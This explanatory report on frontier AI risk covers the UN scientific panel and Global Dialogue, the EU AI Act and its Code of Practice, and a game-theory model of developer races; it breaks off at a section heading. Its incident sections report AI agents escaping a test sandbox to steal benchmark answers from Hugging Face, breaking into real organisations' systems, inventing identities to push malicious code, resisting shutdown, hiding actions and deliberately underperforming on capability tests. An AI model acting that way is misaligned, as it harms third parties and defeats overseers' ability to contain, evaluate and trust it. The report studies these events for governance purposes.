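# Frontier AI risk and international bodies: what the UN, the EU and NATO can do, and what small states can contribute

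## What frontier AI risk asks of governments, and what an international body can do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and search a network for security flaws, and that other companies build products on it. Nearly all the firms able to train one have their headquarters in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its threshold for a frontier model from a 2025 California law: 10^26 computing operations in training. On published estimates, even the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it.

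Frontier AI risk is the danger of large-scale harm from frontier AI models, and it has two main sources. One is misuse, where somebody uses a model to plan a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. The other is loss of human control, where a system acts outside its instructions or resists correction and shutdown. Both cross borders easily. A developer determines a model's abilities during training, and as Schwab and colleagues point out, every system that others build on the model inherits them. A government such as Kenya's or Estonia's therefore has to deal with a finished product from a company it can neither license nor tax. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) add that banks, hospitals and food distributors in many countries may come to depend on the same few providers and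 fail together, even without an attack.

### July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, in a closed environment whose only outside link was a proxy server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and took them from its production database. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

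Newspapers called the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejects the word because people gave the agent a task and it cheated to finish it. His correction is fair, but it would not reassure a government much, since the owner of the ransacked database is harmed just as much even if the intruder was trying to do well in a test.

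Two further disclosures followed, and press accounts often treat all three as one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to escape from the test environment. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

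The third case occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst of them, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI staff had opened the internet connection on purpose. The summer's three cases were therefore one true escape and two failures of containment, all in tests that ran with some safeguards off.

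More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. Fortune (2026) described it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Both men said that current models pose no such threat (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). His warning is best weighed as a forecast of what racing will do to firms.

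Four days later Anthropic's chief executive made the argument himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI plays a growing part in building the next generation of AI, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within days. But the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already disagreed with the July call. On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Union cited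 the incidents and the warnings in a joint call for international oversight, according to The Straits Times's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### Six jobs

Proposals for an international AI body are usually modelled on an organisation from another field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects proposals based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These organisations do very different work, and "an IAEA for AI" could mean anything from a body that writes a glossary to one that sends inspectors. Separating six possible jobs for such a body makes it easier to see what each would need.

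Assessing the science is the least demanding job an international body can take on. A body modelled on the IPCC needs researchers, a small secretariat and enough independence that governments trust its findings. It needs no power over anyone, which is one reason the UN could set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its weak point is that private companies hold most of the data on what AI models can do and how they fail.

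Setting standards means agreeing what counts as an adequate test, a serious incident or a dangerous level of ability. A capability threshold defines such a level, and extra safeguards or talks between states follow once a model passes it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the IAEA's scale for grading nuclear events as a precedent for a shared classification. Writing standards requires engineers and a procedure quick enough to keep the text current. Standards change conduct only when a law or a large customer requires compliance.

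Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, requires skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Access is the scarce one, and the other two are useless without it. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the UK institute has a level of access that no other independent body has achieved, because it has built up trust with the developers. In the July tests, AISI could even work with the developers' protective filters off. But developers can withdraw access that rests on trust. The July incident also showed that a testing body must be able to contain the models it tests, a requirement that few proposals mention.

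The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on the Claude cases is *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A public log like this records only what someone has chosen to disclose. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, states must pass on certain warnings within fixed times, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI gave its public account 24 days after the alarm inside the company, and a rule setting a reporting deadline would aim to shorten that delay. The rule would need legal force and a confidential channel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak areas of present readiness.

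Verifying compliance is the most demanding task for states. To check whether a company has kept to a limit, an inspector must see its training runs, computing centres and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept such access by third parties, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have some of the same access, with the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. That is a start on working out how to verify compliance, but it does not reduce the political difficulty between states.

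The last job is to convene states in a crisis. This takes little money, but it requires contact points that can be reached at night, a trigger agreed beforehand, and a host whose invitation the others accept. Diplomats use the term "convening power" for the ability to bring parties together and set their agenda without being able to compel them. Mengesha argues that without such preparation, the critical conversations will happen for the first time during the emergency, and proposes a registry where laboratories, cloud providers and agencies file their "if this, then that" plans in advance. Mengesha also explains why nobody has built much of this. Everyone benefits from standby capacity, but only those who fund it bear the costs, so each waits for the others to act.

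### Binding law, votes and the size of states

Binding law creates legal duties, while soft law, which includes declarations, codes and principles, creates political or moral ones. Schwab and colleagues sorted the provisions of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% were in binding law; outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Regulators and customers can turn a voluntary practice into an expected one, but a company can still drop it without breaking any rule. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states must then pass laws that bind companies.

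Decision rules matter as much. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision, so Estonia has the same veto in NATO as the United States. Under majority voting, a text can pass despite objections, as in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. Both rules are awkward for frontier AI, because consensus gives a veto to the two countries whose companies need restraining, if they are members, and a majority can outvote those countries without binding them.

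A small state here means a country of fewer than about 10 million people, the threshold the UN's Forum of Small States uses. A middle power has real economic or diplomatic weight without being a superpower. Canada and Germany are the usual examples, though scholars dispute the boundaries, and Schwab and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include Kenya and the whole EU. The distinction matters because Germany can pay for a testing institute and shut developers out of a market they would not want to lose. Barbados, with under 300,000 people, can do neither alone, but it can vote in international bodies and sometimes chair them.

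### A race between two developers

The July statement said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A small example shows how the pressure works and what would relieve it.

Suppose two developers share a market worth 4 units in every round, in proportion to their speed. Safety checks cost 1 unit. A developer that skips them saves the unit and works one and a half times as fast. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a race of this form, and the figures reproduce the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). One developer's earnings per round are:

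| | Rival keeps safety checks | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps safety checks | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 2.4 | 2 |

Skipping the checks raises a developer's earnings from 1 to 2.4 if the rival is careful, and from 0.6 to 2 if the rival is careless. The gain is 1.4 in both cases (1 from the saved cost and 0.4 from the larger market share), so a developer that looks only at the current round skips the checks whatever it expects the rival to do.

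Two careless developers earn 2 each here and two careful ones earn 1, so this is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off than if both had held back. The dilemma appears when risk builds up over the whole race. In the 2026 experiment's model, two careful developers finish with an expected 59 each, and two careless ones with 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual carelessness therefore leaves both worse off once the chance of disaster passes 9/68, about 13%. This threshold reflects only the developers' own losses. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, and that harm is the reason for a government to step in at a lower level of risk than the companies would choose.

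If a third party fines every developer that skips the checks, a fine above 1.4 per round makes safety the better choice against either kind of rival. If it catches only one offender in four, the fine must exceed 5.6, which is more than the entire market is worth in a round. Weak detection makes a credible penalty hard to set, which is why funding and access for testing matter to enforcement.

The penalty can also be exclusion from the market. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers may be found out and lose all their sales. With the numbers above, a careless developer facing a careful rival can expect 2.4 units multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, while staying careful guarantees 1 unit. Staying careful is therefore the better choice once the chance of exclusion exceeds about 58%. By the same arithmetic, if detection is certain but the ban covers only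 part of the market, the territories that impose it must make up more than 58% of sales. A ban by a country with 1% of the market takes only 0.024 units from an offender that stood to gain 1.4. Market-access conditions, which let a product on sale only if its maker meets stated requirements, are therefore a tool for large markets or coalitions.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every unsafe developer can lower social welfare in some short races, because it also stops beneficial innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores a milder design in which developers choose whether to promise safe conduct, and an outside institution, such as the EU or the UN, punishes only those who break their promise. Its weakness is that developers may refuse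 to make the promise.

### Four questions for each case

Any account of who took part has to separate small states from middle powers and show whether the US and Chinese governments and the AI companies were present.

An agreement that only calls for exploring an institution does much less than one that creates an institution with a budget, and either may cover one or several of the six jobs.

When an international text creates legal duties, it matters who has to meet them and who can enforce them. A party that abandons a text with no legal duties risks only its reputation.

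The hardest question to answer is how an agreement changed developers' conduct, because companies also change course for their own reasons. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks amid the trouble with its agents. A change counts as an effect of an agreement only if the developer would not have made it anyway.

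## The United Nations: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has taken up the two of the six jobs that require the least power over others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, assesses the science. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day annual meeting open to every member state, brings governments together. UN members promised to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology adopted in September 2024, but did not settle what the two bodies could do. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* recounts how governments argued about that in New York for several months of 2025.

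### From the compact to resolution 79/325

Costa Rica, a small state of about five million people, and Spain, a middle power, co-facilitated the negotiation. Co-facilitators draft a UN text and look for wording that every delegation can accept. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly's record of the meeting lists it as "adopted without vote".

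The summer's drafts and the final text show what negotiators gave up to reach agreement, most clearly on military AI. In the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the preamble only recalled that the compact concerned the non-military domain. The next draft, of 24 June, had the resolution "focus" on civilian AI. By 17 July the negotiators had turned this into a limit on the activities of the panel and the Dialogue themselves, and the resolution kept that wording. The limit is awkward for frontier AI because the same model can serve a hospital and an army. The panel has since interpreted it as excluding even chemical and biological misuse that falls within the military domain.

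The plan for a political text became more ambitious, then less so. Under the June draft, the review of the compact, due at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, would have included a chapter on AI governance. Under the United Nations draft of 17 July, governments would have negotiated a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse. Under the final resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold "consultations" to agree on "common understandings", which then feed into the review. Such understandings are easier to forget than a declaration, which governments adopt by name and critics can later quote against them.

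The June draft already withheld from the panel the power to recommend policy. It said the panel's reports were to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the negotiators kept that wording that summer. A few provisions became stricter. The June draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and the resolution requires it. The limit of two members per nationality appeared only in the final text.

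Neither body received a budget. The Secretary-General must staff both from existing resources, though donors may add voluntary contributions if these are public. The resolution imposes no duty on any company. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, considered the agreement a substantive step at a time when consensus is hard to find. That is fair, but the resolution required so little of the United States and China that neither had much reason to resist it.

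### Forty members from 37 countries

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. More than 2,600 people applied, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The criteria were expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. UN employees could not serve. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

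The panel's forty members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, which is the maximum. The United States and China, which hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, therefore have a tenth of the seats. Austria, Cabo Verde, Finland, Latvia, Singapore, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, all small states, have one member each. This gives their scientists, but not their governments, a voice in the findings, since members take no instructions.

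The consensus of August 2025 broke down over the appointments to the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass, but then objected to the panel on the ground that AI governance was not the UN's to dictate. A majority could seat the panel over the objection of the country with the most frontier developers, but it could not give the panel a right to see anything those developers hold.

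The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), UN officials support the panel's work but do not direct it, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the first report does not establish the panel's independence.

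### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released that report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it runs no experiments. Ressa told reporters that it included a finding only where there was broad scientific agreement (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)), though members did not have to endorse every sentence. The report is blunter about frontier risk than one would expect from this procedure and a group that includes scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel.

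The panel's members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They find no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and they see growing evidence that some already do not. Agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety rules to avoid shutdown. The panel expects the risk of losing control to grow as people give agents more freedom to act, and warns that the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

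Much of the panel's argument concerns measurement. The companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share, so assurance depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately score low on tests for dangerous abilities. Leading developers hold back models that pass certain risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, without a common standard or an outside check. The panel calls the result an evidence dilemma because governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late.

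The evidence is most concrete for cyberattacks. Within weeks of testing in spring 2026, new models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The same skill helps defenders. With the help of these models, Firefox engineers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

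The panel's members are more cautious about biological and chemical misuse. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but the panel lists the size of the danger among the questions it cannot yet answer with confidence. The panel sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Countries without their own developers can adapt these models and keep their data at home, and no foreign company can cut off access. However, the developer has almost no means of stopping misuse once a model is released. The panel finds that developers have the most control over closed models, but that even this control is insufficient.

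The panel's references show its dependence on the companies. Its cyber case draws on publications by Anthropic, about its Mythos model, and by the Firefox engineers at Mozilla. This is no reason to doubt the flaws, which other people have since patched, but it means that the panel learned of these abilities because the firms decided to publish, and would otherwise have had nothing to synthesise. More members or a larger secretariat would not solve this problem, because the panel needs access to the companies, which the Assembly cannot grant.

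The ban on prescribing policy has mostly held. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Yet in places the report comes close to giving governments advice. It says that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, and it describes a UN-based platform for regular talks between developers, states and scientists as "one promising option".

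### The September brief on loss of control

The resolution lets the panel issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It published the first on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This is very quick for a UN body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes five years or more to complete a full assessment.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the United Nations announcement, Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long expected to cause it had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

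The panel gives two readings of the Hugging Face case. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and that safeguards in general are improving more slowly than abilities. The second, more serious reading is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. Alan Woodward objects that the agents were cheating at a task people had given them. This weakens the idea that the agents were pursuing a goal unrelated to their assignment, but not the rest of the second reading, since an agent that will knowingly break its rules to finish a job is hard to contain whatever the job is. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

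It also suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". At the UN, collective security is the responsibility of the Security Council, where the organisation's difficulties with frontier AI are greatest.

### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met at the Palexpo hall in Geneva, next to two other UN technology events. Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number of people but from more than 170 countries. The Global Network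 Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes an event at which the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The sources may have counted different groups, such as people who registered, people in the hall or visitors to the neighbouring events. All the country counts are below the UN's 193 members, so although "every country has a seat" at the Dialogue, some apparently did not attend.

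The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, spoke in favor of AI adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Technology companies and civil society groups also attended.

The co-chairs' summary, as reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development if states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern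 AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive place to meet. The four points do not mention pre-deployment testing, incident reporting or loss of control, although the panel had presented its findings on control in the same hall.

They also do not commit anybody to anything. The statements that sounded most like pledges were requests to governments and companies from António Guterres, the Secretary-General. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He has since gone further and asked for a global framework for managing AI risks, and others have proposed a new UN institution, but the Dialogue has no power to adopt either.

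### The work of two chairs

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the meeting. Both countries are small states, El Salvador with about six million people and Estonia with fewer than 1.4 million. Under the resolution, the President of the General Assembly appoints one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country for each Dialogue.

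The chairs, López and Tammsaar, were given two tasks, to identify the main topics and to draft the summary. They had limited choice of topics because the resolution already lists seven subjects for the Dialogue. They grouped these into four themes: the wider implications of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight. They also invited states and other groups to co-chair the thematic discussions (Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). Six months of consultation before the meeting brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Over 500 of them asked for the process to continue after July, which is useful support because the Dialogue's future is undecided.

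Chairs have the most freedom in the summary. It appears under their own names, so no delegation has to approve it, and they can include a point that a great power dislikes. But no delegation has to stand by the summary afterwards, and one that strayed far from what governments said would be ignored. López and Tammsaar used this freedom cautiously. Their most pointed claim concerns the UN's own role, and chairs with other priorities could have given the panel's warning on control its own paragraph.

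Tammsaar had hoped for more, saying before the opening that Geneva should bring AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states founded the UN in 1945. Speaking to the press on the first day, López emphasized how eager many member states were to have a say at last (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The two succeeded in bringing delegations from most of the world to a first meeting that had no precedent to copy and no dedicated budget. At a follow-up session, participants from civil society and business asked for more openness about how the agenda took shape. Some wanted concrete commitments before 2027, such as red lines for AI and a principle that systems must remain controllable.

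The chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will have a harder and more important task because they will be responsible for the consultations on common understandings. They will need governments to agree, and a single determined delegation will be able to refuse.

### Capacity first or safety first

When the organisers sorted the written submissions, governments were the only group to rank first capacity-building, meaning money, skills, computing power and institutions for countries that lack them. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they are not a representative sample of world opinion, and a government that ranks safety second or third has not dismissed it. But governments' preferences decide what gets done in a body where each state has an equal seat.

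Voting numbers in the UN General Assembly favour a focus on development. The Group of 77, the UN's coalition of developing countries, has over 130 of the Assembly's 193 members, enough for a two-thirds majority when it votes together. Few of these countries have an AI safety institute, and none except China trains frontier models. For their ministers, the shortage of computing power is an immediate problem, while preventing a rogue AI agent in a Californian laboratory is someone else's responsibility. An article on EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China in Geneva did not mention human rights, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The article concludes that access to technology is the one theme that fits the UN's mandate and could produce real commitments. It found very little in the statements about where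 states might deal with AI as a risk to peace or security.

The same pull is visible elsewhere in the UN system. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the telecommunications agency launched on 2 July, has about 44 members. They include presidents and prime ministers from countries such as Estonia, Iceland, Namibia and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission gives small states about as direct access to these companies as they will get. At its first meeting, on 8 July, it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

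The two priorities, capacity and safety, overlap. The panel counts the ability to test and regulate AI as a kind of capacity, and it finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. According to UN trade officials, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major governance discussions. Training ten Kenyan or Barbadian evaluators would serve both priorities, and a scheme to pay for it could probably pass the General Assembly without serious opposition.

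Safety and capacity-building conflict over open models. Resolution 79/325 puts both "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and the development of open-source software and open models on the Dialogue's agenda. Releasing a capable model for free is the cheapest way to build capacity, but no one can withdraw its dangerous abilities afterwards. Most states need the technology and did not build it, so they will tend to favour release. They may be right for most models. But if a model can find and exploit flaws in a national power grid, the country with the weakest defences has the most to lose, and the panel notes that the global South is disproportionately exposed to misuse for this reason.

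### The veto and the consensus rule

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind all member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. Inspectors of large training runs would have to visit American and Chinese companies, and the United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto a resolution ordering the inspections. An "IAEA for AI" would face the same obstacle indirectly, because the nuclear agency reports breaches of safeguards agreements to the Council and relies on it for enforcement.

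Despite the veto, the Security Council can bind every state without a treaty when all five permanent members want it to. It did so in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and to pass laws to that end. Criminal misuse of frontier models endangers both the United States and China, so a similarly narrow resolution against it is conceivable, though not, for now, one that would slow either country's developers.

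The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, show how long consensus can take. States began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In 2017 they moved the work to a formal group of experts, and in 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which create no legal duties. In 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The parties asked the group only to formulate elements of a possible instrument and to report to their Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026.

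In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The treaty talks in Geneva require consensus, so Russia alone can block an agreement there. The chair of the expert group has redrafted the text but cannot get it adopted if a state objects. After more than a decade, the talks have produced no binding rule. Frontier AI is in some ways a harder case, because private companies hold the systems and the systems' abilities change within months.

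### Arguments for the UN and against it

The best argument for the UN is that no other body could have given the panel's report the same standing. Scientists from rival powers agreed on it, and the Secretary-General's office could send it to all 193 members as their own. A ministry in Dakar or Riga that doubts a company's account of its model can now cite a report that neither an American firm nor a Chinese agency wrote. The panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)). If states ever negotiate limits on frontier models, they will need an agreed description of the danger, and it is better to have one before they start.

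The other argument for a UN role is legitimacy. If a few rich countries write the rules, the many that had no part in them will be suspicious, and those countries will also host data centres, buy models and suffer attacks. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

Others in that discussion found the Dialogue abstract and its future unclear. The panel's members have three-year terms, but the Assembly has set places and dates for only two Dialogues and will decide whether to continue them when it reviews the compact. Participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate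 existing institutions. That is a sensible ambition, but it depends on those institutions having powers of their own. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require a developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. They can affect OpenAI or Anthropic only if a regulator, a court or a large customer takes up the panel's findings.

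## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union can order a developer to hand over documents, reduce a risk or take a model off sale, which the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue cannot do. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly to companies in all 27 member states. In the same year the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states best known for the European Court of Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Both texts are binding law in form, but the AI Act creates duties for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while the treaty creates duties for governments, which then decide how much to require of companies.

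### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and a stricter set for those with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, where the stricter rules start. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU can regulate some models that fall short of the frontier as Schwab and colleagues define it.

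Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. Doubling the parameters and keeping the same data raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

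The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisers. It will probably need this option, because training computation is only a rough guide to ability. A developer can get more ability from less training by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

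### Duties and incident reports

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
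- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The list covers both sources of frontier AI risk, misuse and loss of human control. Developers who publish a model's weights are still bound by the duties. According to EUbusiness, models already on sale before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027.

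Under the Act, a developer can release and sell a frontier model without a licence or other official approval. The developer judges its own compliance, and the authorities check afterwards.

### The Code of Practice

The duty to assess and reduce risks is vague, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to defining in advance which levels of risk it will accept, testing the model against them, usually with outside evaluators, and sending the authorities a report on the model by the time of release.

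The safety chapter also defines "undue delay" in days. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in took 24 days. A first report that slow would miss all of these deadlines, though the rule may not cover an accident in testing.

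Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral among the signatories. When the Commission first published its list in August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer had joined.

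The Code still lets each developer that signs it define its own capability thresholds, the practice the UN panel complained of, although the developer must now write them down and justify them to a regulator. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that developers are not required to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let a regulator see that two companies' "passes" mean different things, but not which of them is good enough.

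### The AI Office since August 2026

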